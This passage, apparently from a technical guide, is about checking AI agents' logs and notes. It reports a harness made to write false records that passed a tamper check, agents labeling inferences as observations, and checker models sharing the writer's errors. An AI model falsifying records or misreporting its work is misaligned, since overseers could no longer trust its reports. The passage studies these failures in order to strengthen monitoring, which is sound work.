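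The log may be incomplete or false. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, and its tamper check passed all 28 because it could detect only changes made after the records were written. They also found an error they had not planned: SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, had left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

To detect such gaps, the researchers kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between it and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A shop owner may have little reason to fear a falsified log, but calls missing from the log would still lead to wrong verdicts on correctly labeled notes.

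Passing a check also doesn't determine how confident the reader should be. Basu reports that 98.7% of claims rated "fully verified" were correct, compared with 71.2% of claims without supporting evidence. These figures come from constructed scenarios and would differ with another set of tools and errors, so a developer can't simply reuse them as confidence labels.

### Whether the checking model shares the writer's errors

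A model checking a note may mistake an inference for an observation, just as the model that wrote the note did. In the example above, the checker could miss the 30 mislabeled inferences for this reason. Code can find the wrong counts without relying on either model's judgment.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

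$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the agent wrote 150 inferences and marked 30 of them "observed", so $p_1$ is 0.2. The table shows how many of those 30 false labels each checker would miss. The error rates are invented, but Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them.

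| Checker | Inferences it would accept as observations | Correlation | Missed, of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 15 |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 12 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 9 |
| Independent errors | 20% | 0 | 6 |

A checker that is wrong about a fifth of all inferences can miss half of the ones the writer got wrong. Using a checker from another model family helps a little, but halving the checker's error rate helps more.

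The measured benefit of using models from different families was even smaller. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal states, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%). Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge fixed statements, such as "61 is larger than 72". A model checking a note, by contrast, can read the log entry, so it has a better chance of catching the writer's mistake.

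Other studies disagree about how much errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem could grow as models improve. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded agents' work. On average, the graders' sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

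In the main test by Sanayei and colleagues, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8. Claude models checking its work wrongly passed 38 to 60 of the requirements it hadn't met, while models from other developers wrongly passed 21 to 63. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so this rough comparison gives no clear sign that Claude models were more lenient toward another Claude model. The study wasn't designed to test this, however.

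*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. One review by the original model in a fresh session was about as accurate as one by GPT-5.4, but the two found partly different errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors, and one review by each model found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. A weaker reviewer from another developer did no better than the original model. A harness developer who can use only one checking model should therefore choose it by its accuracy on a sample of hand-checked notes, even if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the notes.
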